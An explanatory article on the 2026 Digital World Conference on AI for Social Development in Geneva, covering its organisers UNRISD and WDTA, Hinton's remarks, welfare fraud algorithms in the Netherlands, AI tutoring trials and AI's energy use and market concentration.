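# The 2026 Digital World Conference on AI for Social Development in Geneva

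## The conference, its organisers and its speakers

The 2026 Digital World Conference was a one-day meeting on how artificial intelligence affects jobs, incomes and public services. It took place on 21 April at the Palais des Nations, the seat of the United Nations in Geneva. Its organisers were the UN Research Institute for Social Development (UNRISD), a small research body within the UN system, and the World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), a non-governmental organisation that publishes security standards for AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whom the press calls the "godfather of AI", spoke by video link at the end of the day, and his remarks take up much of the press coverage.

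"Social development" is an old UN term for improvement in people's living conditions and social relations. It covers poverty, inequality, work, care and access to services, and the term is distinct from economic growth because growth can leave all of these unchanged. In *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer*, an article for the UN's news service, Okic reports that the conference linked AI to social development through four subjects: social protection (pensions, child benefits, unemployment pay, health cover), labour markets, education and the green energy transition. According to *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP in Digital Journal, participants were also unhappy with the international debate about AI, which they felt was driven mostly by technical advances and commercial uses, with less attention to inequality,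 work and public services.

Attendees had to register and wait for approval, according to the event's registration page, the United Nations' *2026 Digital World Conference (DWC)* (2026). This is common for meetings in guarded buildings, but it still places the event somewhere between a public lecture open to anyone and a session of a UN body, where governments vote.

The registration page gives the conference's subtitle as "Digital Technology for Social Development", while Okic's article gives it as "AI for Social Development". The conference name and city match, so this is one event with two subtitles. Perhaps the organisers narrowed the theme beforehand, or someone at UN News preferred the shorter, more topical term. Both press accounts deal with AI and hardly mention other digital technology, so the second subtitle better describes what people discussed. Readers looking for documents may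 need to search for both.

### UNRISD

The economists Jan Tinbergen and Gunnar Myrdal conceived UNRISD, which dates from 1 August 1963. According to UN Today's *62 years of bold questions and lasting change*, an anniversary article in the institute's own voice, they believed that neglecting the social side would undermine development as a whole, and they wanted the UN to have a research arm separate from its advisory and operational work.

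The same article reviews the institute's research by decade, and two of the projects it describes bear on the conference. In the 1960s UNRISD worked on social indicators that could stand beside economic ones, which it says laid foundations for the Human Development Index of 1990. In the 1970s it studied the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops through poorer countries. Its researchers found that the new technology could push small farmers to the margins in societies that were already unequal, and that institutions did much to shape the result. UNRISD brought much the same question about AI to the Palais in 2026, asking how the arrangements around a technology that raises output determine who gains from it.

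UNRISD's formal mandate is "policy-relevant research on the social dimensions of development", according to its *Report of the Board of the United Nations Research Institute* (2024). An independent Board governs the institute and reports to the Commission for Social Development, a body of member states. When it wrote the 2024 report, the Board had eleven nominated members, plus the director. This arrangement gives UNRISD no power to make rules, so its conferences have no more legal force than its papers. The institute can publish, hold meetings and brief governments, which can use or ignore what they hear. In 2023 and 2024 its staff took part in more than 472 expert meetings and similar advisory activities.

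UNRISD also has little money. It receives nothing from the UN's regular budget and depends on voluntary contributions, chiefly from governments and foundations. Two of its oldest backers, the Swedish and Swiss development agencies, gave $1.19 million between them in 2022 but stopped their institutional funding after that year. UNRISD covered the gap with about $1.3 million from its reserves, which left roughly $205,000 in them. The Board wrote that the institute's finances had "reached a crisis point" in the last quarter of 2024. The institute had nine staff members on 1 November 2024.

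The estimated income of $7.3 million for the two years overstates UNRISD's financial security. Some $2.9 million of it belonged to socialprotection.org, an independent knowledge-sharing platform that UNRISD has hosted since 2024 for a 6 per cent administration fee. Only about $1.4 million came without a donor's instructions on how to spend it, and this kind of money pays for managers, administrators and communications staff. Expenditure exceeded income, at an estimated $7.9 million. An institute in this position has an obvious reason to share the work of a large conference with a partner, but this is an inference from the accounts. Neither press report of the conference mentions who paid for it.

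AI appears to be a fairly new subject for UNRISD. Its strategy for 2021 to 2025 set up five programmes: social policy, gender justice, alternative economies, environmental and climate justice, and an office in Bonn that promotes the use of its research. None of them focuses on digital technology. In the summary of its annual report for 2025, UNRISD (2026) named inequality, gender justice, care, taxation, just transitions (making the shift to a low-carbon economy fair to workers and poor people) and the social and solidarity economy, which includes cooperatives. The list does not include AI. According to the same summary, UNRISD held more than 90 events in 2025, compared with 52 in the previous two years combined. It could offer a conference on AI a network of over 400 researchers, 62 per cent of them from the global South, and long experience in asking who benefits from a policy.

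The director is Magdalena Sepúlveda Carmona, a Chilean human rights lawyer who took up the post on 1 November 2024. ITU's *Draft Programme* for a UN meeting on cities and virtual worlds lists her in that role in spring 2026, with a biography. She was the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights from 2008 to 2014, and before that a staff attorney at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Her background suggests an interest in rights-based governance, meaning rules that start from people's legal rights and give them notice, reasons, appeal and remedy when a system affects them. Okic reports that discussions at the conference stressed the need for such governance. There is no record of whether Sepúlveda spoke there.

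Her institute may not remain a separate body. On 27 February 2026, less than two months before the conference, UN officials briefed the General Assembly on a plan to make UNRISD a new institute within the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching network. The plan is part of UN80, the reform programme that Secretary-General António Guterres launched in March 2025. Global Issues' *UN unveils bold overhaul of strained humanitarian system* (2026) attributes the plan to concerns that the UN's training and research bodies overlap, cost too much and are financially fragile. UNRISD's own Board would probably agree about the financial fragility. The training half of the reform has since advanced. On 3 September 2026 the General Assembly endorsed the merger of the UN's staff college with the UN Institute for Training and Research (UNSSC, 2026). No decision on UNRISD's own move has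 come to light.

### The World Digital Technology Academy

WDTA's background, by contrast, is in corporate cybersecurity. Its executive chairman and co-founder is Yale Li. According to the publisher's biography in BPB Online's *About the Authors*, he spent more than fifteen years at Microsoft in the United States, where his posts included global chief security architect, and worked for a time as international chief security officer at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Li also chairs the Greater China Region of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association for cloud computing security. The two organisations have run events together. His career partly explains why WDTA mostly produces test methods and security requirements for AI systems.

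The other prominent figure is Peter Major, the honorary chairman. He has also held a UN post, as vice-chair of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), an intergovernmental body that meets in Geneva each year. WDTA has been open about both roles. The speaker list for a 2024 panel, World Digital Technology Academy's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2024), gives both titles, as does a press release of July 2025. Science and Technology Daily's *UN Meet Focuses on Global Digital Identity Framework* (2024), a Chinese newspaper article, calls him WDTA's founding chairman and the Hungarian representative.

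Having Major, a vice-chair of the CSTD, as an officer does not make WDTA a UN body, nor does it mean that the commission endorses the NGO's standards. It does give WDTA a senior figure who knows from the inside how the Geneva commissions work, which is useful for an organisation that wants governments to listen. Neither press account mentions Major or Li at the April 2026 conference.

WDTA has said openly that it wants governments to listen to it. The panel just mentioned was a side event, a meeting that an outside group arranges alongside an official UN session, in this case the CSTD's session of April 2024. World Digital Technology Academy's concept note, *27th CSTD Side Event* (2024), lists as one aim to "provide inputs to the UN and its Member States" as they design AI governance and monitoring programmes. The Cloud Security Alliance's Greater China Region co-organised the event, which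 Li moderated in the Palais des Nations. The listed panellists included the director of the US standards institute NIST and a manager from OpenAI, both by video, along with people from Google DeepMind and the Chinese payments company Ant Group. The organisers reserved the last part of the event to introduce WDTA's new standards.

Five months later WDTA held an event on digital identity as part of the UN's Summit of the Future. Science and Technology Daily reported addresses by Guterres and by Philemon Yang, then president of the General Assembly. WDTA again released standards, three in all, and announced a headquarters for the Americas. ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, also lists WDTA as a co-organiser of a session on health evidence and generative AI in July 2026, after the Geneva conference. The session was part of the forum of the World Summit on the Information Society, a long-running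 UN process on digital policy.

WDTA is an NGO, so its standards are not binding. They matter to the extent that companies adopt them and that regulators or customers take a certificate seriously, and both are more likely if diplomats have discussed the standards in a UN building. A sceptic would say that WDTA is using the UN's reputation to gain credibility. A more charitable reading, which is compatible with the first, is that side events exist so that outside groups can put technical proposals before governments, and that security tests for AI are a reasonable thing to propose. Either way, convening a whole conference jointly with a UN institute is a step up from holding a side event of an hour or so at someone else's session.

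### The consultation of July 2025

The partnership was at least nine months old by the time of the conference. On 11 July 2025 UNRISD and WDTA jointly hosted a "Global Consultation on the Social Aspects of Digital Technologies and AI" at the UN in Geneva. This account comes from WDTA's own press release, which TechNode Global published four days later as *WDTA Sets a New Global Benchmark for Single AI Agent Safety Testing* (2025). The release is mainly about a product that WDTA unveiled at the consultation, a standard for testing the security of AI agents while they run. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

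Major said that fair data governance and AI safety tied to ethics and social values were key to sustainable development, and he called for legal systems, cooperation and technical standards to achieve this. Li said that technologies become far harder to govern once they are established in society, a problem he called the Collingridge dilemma. He therefore argued that testing and certification should be in place before then.

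Li's remark covers only half of the dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are plain, the technology is expensive to change. Li drew a conclusion about timing from the second problem. The first is the awkward one for people who write standards, because a test written early can only check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. A security engineer can anticipate an agent that leaks data. It is harder for an engineer to foresee that a benefits office will come to rely on a scoring system and that claimants will have no way to contest the score. That problem is much closer to what UNRISD studies, so the two organisations had, at least on paper, something to offer each other.

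The release gives no way to judge how far they did so in July 2025. It quotes only Major and Li, both from WDTA, and does not report what UNRISD's researchers contributed or what the consultation concluded about social aspects. The April 2026 coverage, by contrast, gives prominence to social protection, education and vulnerable groups, and does not mention WDTA's standards. UNRISD may have had more say in the second meeting, but it is equally possible that a company-style press release and two news articles would have emphasised different things anyway.

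### Who spoke

Hinton's field is artificial neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Today's large AI models are neural networks. He left Google in 2023, warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. He is British-Canadian and was 78 at the time of the conference. According to AFP's story in Digital Journal, he spoke about the regulation of AI, the jobs it will replace, and whether people can coexist with AI more intelligent than themselves.

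He is the only conference speaker whom either press account names, and the UN registration page carries no programme or speaker list.

Okic's UN News article covers a whole week of AI diplomacy, and not everyone in it spoke at the conference. Pedro Manuel Moreno, the acting head of the UN's trade and development body UNCTAD, appears a few paragraphs after Hinton, but he was speaking at the CSTD when he warned that a few economies and firms hold the capacity to build AI. The two events are easy to confuse because the commission's 29th session ran from 20 to 24 April, according to the eTrade for all calendar, and met in the same building on the day of the conference. IT for Change's *29th Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD)* (2026) records, for example, that Anita Gurumurthy of that organisation spoke at the Palais des Nations on 21 April. She was on a CSTD panel about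 the follow-up to the information-society summit and had no recorded part in the conference.

Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, was not in Switzerland. Okic reports that on the Wednesday, the day after the conference, Ressa was in Madrid opening the first in-person meeting of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which she co-chairs with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The article mentions Bengio only as her co-chair.

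Okic also quotes Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the ITU, and Amandeep Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, but doesn't say where either of them was speaking. Bogdan-Martin's quotation is about a "second great divergence" between countries that shape AI and countries that merely consume it. Gill's praises a "first ever such confluence of science and policy". It follows a description of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of all UN member states that was due to open in July, and evidently refers to it. Gill discussed the Dialogue at a press briefing on 21 April with the two ambassadors who co-chair it, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. UN Geneva's published summary of the briefing doesn't mention the conference. Gill was in Geneva during the conference, but there is no evidence that he or Bogdan-Martin spoke at it.

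### Two accounts of one day

This section relies heavily on two press accounts, which overlap surprisingly little, and there is no published programme to check them against. AFP's story is almost entirely about Hinton. It is the source for his appearance by video link at the end, his views on jobs and coexistence, and his guess at how little of the work on AI goes into making it safer. It places the conference in Geneva but does not mention UNRISD or WDTA, which convened it.

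Okic's UN News article includes the organisers, the subtitle and the four subjects, which AFP left out. It also has the fullest statement of what participants wanted, which was transparent, accountable and rights-based AI governance to address bias, opaque algorithms and the concentration of data in a few very large companies. It has little on Hinton beyond his comparison of AI to a car and a general plea that AI should serve societies. It omits his comments on jobs and coexistence, and the fact that he was not in the room.

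The accounts overlap in quoting Hinton's phrase "a very fast car with no steering wheel", but they use it differently. In AFP's version, Hinton says opponents of regulation see it as a brake, and replies that such a car is what they want. Okic applies the phrase to AI itself and includes a remark missing from AFP's version, in which Hinton tells delegates that a car without a brake is trouble on a hill and a car without a steering wheel is worse. The quotations fit together well enough as parts of one passage. The UN article's headline, with its call to "apply the brakes", fits less well because Hinton emphasises steering in both sets of quotations.

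The two accounts also differ in independence. AFP is an outside agency, while UN News belongs to the UN, whose institute co-hosted the meeting. That makes UN News a good source for who convened the day and what was on the agenda, but a weaker one for the quality of the discussion. Both accounts are vague about the discussion. They report what "participants" raised or stressed without naming them, and they quote only Hinton directly, so readers cannot tell whether a concern came from one panellist or was shared by the whole room. Neither account gives an attendance figure or records a question or reply after Hinton finished speaking.

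## AI in social protection, education and energy: benefits, errors and accountability

Participants complained that debates about AI neglect its social effects. This is a fair description of the headlines, but by April 2026 economists and journalists had gathered a good deal of evidence on what happens when a welfare office or a school starts to use AI. None of it appears in the coverage of the conference.

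Neither press account defines "AI for social development". Given what the UN means by social development, the phrase most naturally covers the use and governance of AI, judged by how people live and relate to one another, including who gets a pension on time, who loses a benefit by mistake and which children learn to read. "AI for economic growth" is judged by output. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* is an example of the growth approach, and Stanford Graduate School of Business' announcement of an event about the report presents AI as "a rare path to greater prosperity" for developing economies. The report also covers risks and government services, so the two approaches share much of their material. They differ on systems that raise output but leave some people worse off, a result that a growth economist may accept as a trade-off but a social researcher will treat as the main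 finding.

Charitable AI projects, often called "AI for social good", start from a tool and a good cause. *AI for social good*, by J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials, describes voice recognition software that could check how well a child reads in a local language. Such projects may help many people. But a charity can choose whom it serves and leave when the money runs out, while a benefits office has to deal with everybody who qualifies, including people who don't want an algorithm involved in their case. A ministry that takes over a successful pilot therefore needs rules on errors and complaints that the pilot may not have needed.

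UNRISD appears to have written little on the subject. It published a think piece, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of the Social Contract*, in a series meant to influence the November 2025 social development summit in Qatar. UN Today lists the challenges of digitalisation and AI among the institute's plans, with misinformation and the manipulation of public trust as examples. No UNRISD study appears to measure what AI does in a benefits office or a classroom. The Qatar summit drew almost the opposite complaint to the one in Geneva. Castel-Branco, of the University of the Witwatersrand, wrote that speakers there offered solutions "generously coated in digital fairy dust" and kept silent about the unequal distribution of power in the global economy.

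### Transparent, accountable and rights-based

Okic's article lists the three adjectives participants used for good AI governance but does not define them. The adjectives are more useful if each has a distinct meaning than if all three are read as synonyms for "responsible".

A system is transparent if people outside the agency can find out that it exists, what data and rules it uses, and how often it is wrong. It is accountable if a specific official or body must answer for its results to someone who can force a change, such as a tribunal, an auditor or a parliament. Governance is rights-based if it gives affected people notice, reasons, a way to appeal and a remedy, and limits what the agency may do to them even if its software is accurate.

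An agency could publish its scoring formula in full and offer no appeal. It would be transparent and not accountable: a claimant could work out exactly why she lost her benefit and be unable to do anything about it. The reverse can also happen, when a court has the power to overturn decisions but the scoring stays secret, although few people will challenge a score they have never heard of. An agency might even publish everything and answer to parliament each year while it stops payments on mere suspicion. That agency fails on rights. (Appeal belongs under both of the last two headings. The difference is that an auditor can hold an agency to account without the claimant ever taking part, whereas a right is hers to use.)

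Failures of the first kind have occurred in European welfare offices. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes an automated system in Rotterdam that put hundreds of welfare recipients under investigation each year, using data that included their mental health history and the languages they spoke. Few realised that it had scored them. In Denmark, Amnesty International's researchers asked a contractor that develops fraud-control algorithms about its work for the welfare authorities. The company cited confidentiality, according to the researchers' account on the site of GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

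### What a fraud flag is worth

Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000,000 claimants, of whom 1 per cent, or 10,000, are committing fraud. Its screening system flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claimants and 5 per cent of the honest ones. The system therefore catches 9,000 fraudulent claimants and misses 1,000, but it also flags 49,500 honest ones (5 per cent of 990,000). About 85 per cent of the 58,500 people it flags have done nothing wrong.

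In general, if *p* is the share of claimants committing fraud, *s* the share of fraud that the system catches and *f* the share of honest people it wrongly flags, then

innocent share of those flagged = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*].

Here that is 0.0495 / (0.0495 + 0.009), or 0.846. The share is high because fraud is rare. There are 99 honest claimants for each dishonest one, so a small error rate among honest claimants produces more flags than a high detection rate among dishonest ones. Even if the system caught every fraudster, 83 per cent of the flagged people would still be innocent. Fewer false alarms would help, but *f* would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent before even half of the flagged people were guilty.

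None of the three demands would directly change these figures. Transparency would show investigators, claimants and legislators that 85 per cent of the people flagged are innocent, so they would know not to treat a flag as proof. An agency that advertises only its 90 per cent detection rate misleads nearly everyone, even though the figure is true. Accountability would require somebody to answer for the 49,500 innocent people flagged. An auditor could make the agency raise the score at which it flags people, which would spare more innocent people but miss more fraud, and a tribunal could reverse individual decisions.

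Under rights-based rules, all 58,500 would keep receiving payments until an investigator had evidence against them. They would learn that they were under suspicion and why, and anyone who lost money wrongly would get it back with compensation. Without such rules, an honest claimant who is flagged can lose the money she needs for rent, rather than just facing some worry and an interview.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

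From 2013, the Dutch government used an algorithm to predict which parents were likely to commit childcare-benefit fraud, according to Nature's *To make AI fair, here’s what we must learn to do*. The algorithm treated low income and dual nationality as risk factors. Officials penalised families without proof of fraud and demanded that they repay years of allowances. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021.

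A parliamentary inquiry looked at a longer period, 2004 to 2019. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that parents had to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of very small mistakes. Social workers removed over 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. The inquiry commission called the authorities "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights".

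Compensation was slow and poorly targeted. By January 2024, 68,376 people had come forward and 33,335 had passed a light check, meant to be quick, that entitled them to €30,000 each (DutchNews.nl, 2024). In June 2026 the newspaper NRC found that the finance ministry had paid at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, despite warnings from officials, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Some real victims were still waiting, and the government told the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, that it aimed to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027. The number of victims therefore remains uncertain.

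If the dates are right, the algorithm caused less of the harm to Dutch parents than the usual account suggests, because the period that the inquiry condemned began nine years before the algorithm was introduced. Requiring full repayment for a small mistake was a human policy, and the software helped select, in a discriminatory way, the people it was applied to. A perfectly fair algorithm would have spread the repayment demands more evenly, but they would still have ruined families. In *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Frota (2026), an official of the International Labour Office, argues that whether automation erodes rights depends less on the algorithm than on the policy logic behind it.

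### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam designed Smart Check, a project it began in 2019, with this history in mind. The city's caseworkers review each new welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or turn up at the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to take over the initial review, send fewer people for investigation and be right more often. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

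Its designers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how much each piece of information adds to a score. It used 15 of them, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved. The Participation Council, 15 people who included benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. It wrote in March 2022 that only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, which made the algorithm "disproportionate". The council had a point. With 3 per cent fraud, the imaginary system above would still flag nearly two innocent people for each guilty one. (Smart Check looked for faulty applications of all kinds, though,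 and fraud is only part of that.)

For the city's first model, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these error figures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of those flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
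| Blameless applicants' chance of a flag | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants on the first, third and fourth measures, and harder on Dutch applicants on the second. The city chose to equalise the third because it wanted the burden of wrongful investigation to fall evenly. Equalising any of the others would also be defensible, but a model cannot equalise all four unless both groups contain the same share of blameless people. This is because the third figure equals the first multiplied by the second, and also equals the fourth multiplied by the share of blameless people in the group. The figures imply that this share was about 53 per cent for Dutch applicants and 40 per cent for the others, according to labels that the city admitted were open to interpretation.

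To correct the bias, the team reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose past files had merited investigation and more to those whose files had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. On the test data, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants nearly vanished, but the gap between parents and non-parents grew.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than foreigners to be. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found something barely improved. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot that November. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

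The training data explain part of the failure. Over half of the cases in them merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the real population, so the model greatly overestimated how many cases merited investigation. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the city set the flagging threshold too low for this reason, and raising it would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for some of it because there were so few applications. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened, and Amsterdam's experience supports using live trials over desk tests.

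Amsterdam did better on transparency than almost any other city. It gave the journalists its code and ran their tests on data that it could not legally share. It also described Smart Check in a public register of government algorithms. But the entry, *Researchworthiness*, still lists as an advantage that the model can pick out applications "better than a staff member". Officials last changed the entry in September 2025, about two years after they learned that this was false. The city's record on accountability is decent. An official answerable to the city council ended the project and explained why, although councillors first heard of the pilot in the month it was due to start. The city did worst on rights, because it continued the experiment after the Participation Council said that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop.

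### Are caseworkers any better?

When Amsterdam measured the bias of its Smart Check model, it also measured that of its caseworkers, probably for the first time. The caseworkers were also unfair, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, and nobody can inspect their intuitions the way they can inspect a model's weights. "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" asks Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant quoted in the Pulitzer Center story. Loek Berkers, who worked on Smart Check, says that ending it was a decision to return to a biased process. The city has promised a report on that process but has postponed it several times.

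A model trained on caseworkers' old files can repeat their mistakes, so it is not an independent alternative to them. A prejudiced caseworker affects only the files they handle, and a colleague may disagree, but a bad threshold affects every applicant in the city at once. Henk Kroon, who advises benefit claimants, fears that officers will "hide themselves behind digital walls". Claimants seem to share the worry. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly.

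These replies justify caution about installing a model, but they don't show that the caseworkers are fair. Chen is right that both should meet the same standard, and the sensible way to do that is to raise the one for humans. Notice, reasons and appeal are as useful against careless officials as against faulty software. None of this would have saved Smart Check, however, because the city wanted it to outperform the caseworkers and it didn't do so in the pilot.

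Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, suggested using an algorithm instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Such a system would also make many mistakes, but a person flagged in error would only receive an unnecessary letter. Agencies can also save time without treating anyone as a suspect. In South Korea, the workers' compensation service automated 14 routine processes and saved an average of 26 minutes per claim, equal to the work of 41 full-time staff, according to figures from the International Labour Organization on eTrade for all. This automation of repetitive office tasks involved little AI, and it may be better value for many agencies.

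### A tutoring trial in Sierra Leone

The conference also discussed labour markets and education. Hinton argued that retraining cannot make up for the jobs AI will take, but the evidence on education is more encouraging. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, describes the best evidence from a poor country, a randomised trial in Sierra Leone. It enrolled 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly chose half of the classes to use Gemini. Teachers in those classes used it in about half of their lessons for eight weeks, in a mode that asks guiding questions and seldom gives the answer. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device. The other classes carried on as usual, though their teachers had received the same training.

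Pupils in the Gemini classes finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. The figure includes everyone in those classes, even pupils who were not keen. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a benchmark from the economist Matthew Kraft, in which the median effect across 747 education trials was 0.10. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

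Ghahramani (2026) acknowledges in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that Google was testing its own product and that its charitable arm helped pay for the study. But the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, and an outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The gain over eight weeks is credible, but it is not known whether it lasts.

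Google also translates the gain of 0.258 standard deviations into 1.2 to 1.7 years of schooling. The arithmetic is correct, but the result sounds more impressive than it is, largely because children in low- and middle-income countries learn little in an ordinary school year. A year of school there adds only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations to pupils' literacy, according to a World Bank estimate in *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, and dividing 0.258 by those numbers gives the range in years.

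Pupils who started with stronger mathematical skills gained more, which is an awkward finding for social development. The effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation of initial skill. If the relation is a straight line, a pupil one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06, and one equally far above it gained about 0.45. Google reports this openly and says it wants the opposite. A ministry that bought the system for every school because of the average effect could improve results overall but widen the gap between pupils, and this would count as a success in growth statistics.

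An earlier trial in Nigeria found similar results. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, measured a gain of 0.23 in English after six weeks of after-school sessions with Microsoft's Copilot, and stronger pupils again gained more. Because the sessions added teaching time, some of the gain may have come from the extra hours and the teachers present. In Sierra Leone the AI lessons replaced ordinary ones, so that trial better isolates the effect of the AI.

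Results from a richer country suggest that expectations should be modest. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Access to Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches pupils on Khan Academy exercises, raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as the exercises do without AI. Pupils mostly ignored the tutor. The median pupil wrote to it on a third of practice days, and in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. In Sierra Leone, a teacher planned each lesson around the tool and led a discussion afterwards, which may explain most of the difference in results.

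### Energy

The press accounts list the green energy transition as a topic but don't include what anyone said about it. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, expects the electricity use of data centres to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3 per cent of world electricity demand. The energy needed for each AI task is falling at least tenfold every year, but people are using AI more and for more energy-intensive tasks. Making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

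However, the IEA estimates that known uses of AI, such as tuning industrial processes, could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption. That is roughly 3,600 terawatt-hours, nearly four times what data centres are expected to use in 2030. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's benefit, because most of the data centres are already planned or under construction, whereas the savings depend on energy companies finding skills and data that many of them lack. The agency also calculates that if AI speeds up economic growth, the extra activity could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, which might cancel out the whole saving.

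World totals also do not show who pays. A large data centre may need new power lines and generating capacity, and if regulators spread the cost over all customers, poor households nearby will help to pay for it. The IEA points out, however, that governments decide how to divide such costs, and that special tariffs can make data centres pay their share.

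## The concentration of AI in a few countries and companies

The tutoring trials in Sierra Leone and Nigeria both used products from very large American companies. Participants in Geneva worried about companies of this size, and Okic reports particular concern about how much data "a privileged few massive corporations" hold. But data is only part of what makes such a company powerful, and people often quote figures on different kinds of concentration as if they measured the same thing.

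### Data, computing power, models and income

A few companies or countries might own most of the data, most of the computing power or the leading models, or they might collect most of the income, and each claim needs its own evidence. Data is the hardest to measure, because a hospital's records may be worth more to an AI developer than a much larger collection of duplicated video.

UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) puts about a third of the world's top 500 supercomputers in the United States, with more than half of the total performance. China had 80, with less than a tenth of the American machines' combined performance. The ranking uses Linpack, a benchmark for scientific computing, so it is a loose guide to AI capacity. In a speech the day before the conference, *29th session of the Commission on Science and Technology for Sustainable Development*, Bogdan-Martin (2026)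 said that only 33 countries have computing power suited to running AI models and 24 have enough to train them. The global South has half the world's internet users but less than a tenth of its data centre capacity.

Private companies also produce more AI models than governments and universities combined. Part of the reason is the cost of training a leading model, which according to UNCTAD has multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016, or by about 1,100 over eight years. The chip designer Nvidia was an early winner in income. Its market value more than tripled in 2023, to $1.2 trillion, and nearly tripled again in 2024. Nvidia achieved this by selling hardware, without a popular chatbot or a large store of personal data, so income from AI does not always go to the companies with the most data.

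Advantages in AI tend to reinforce each other. If a company runs a popular chatbot, its engineers can learn from users' conversations where the model goes wrong and train a better one, which attracts more users and subscriptions. The company spends the money on more chips, which let it train a larger model on more data. UNCTAD describes much the same loop between infrastructure, data and skills. The link from money to chips is probably the strongest, since hardware makes up more than half the cost of developing a leading model. In 2023 American companies attracted $67 billion of private AI investment, 70 per cent of the world total, against $7.8 billion for China and $1.4 billion for India.

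### The $4.8 trillion market

UNCTAD's best-known figure is about income. It projects that the world market for AI will grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. The sum is total revenue from sales of AI products and services, and the growth it implies is

(4,800 / 189)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.38, or 38 per cent a year.

UNCTAD took each technology's growth rate from commercial market research and applied it to the years 2023 to 2033. For AI, its annex lists a single source, a report by the firm Facts and Factors. Because the rate compounds over ten years, the result is very sensitive to that firm's estimate. At 28 per cent a year, the market would reach about $2.2 trillion, less than half of UNCTAD's projection.

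UN Geneva's *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025) compares the $4.8 trillion with Germany's economy, and Moreno, in his statement for UNCTAD's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 29th session*, compares it with Japan's. Both comparisons give a sense of scale, but GDP counts only the value added at each stage of production, while the $4.8 trillion is sales revenue, which can count the same dollar several times. If a bank pays a software firm for an AI service, and the firm pays a cloud company to run it, both payments count as sales. UNCTAD also warns of some double counting because technologies such as AI and big data overlap.

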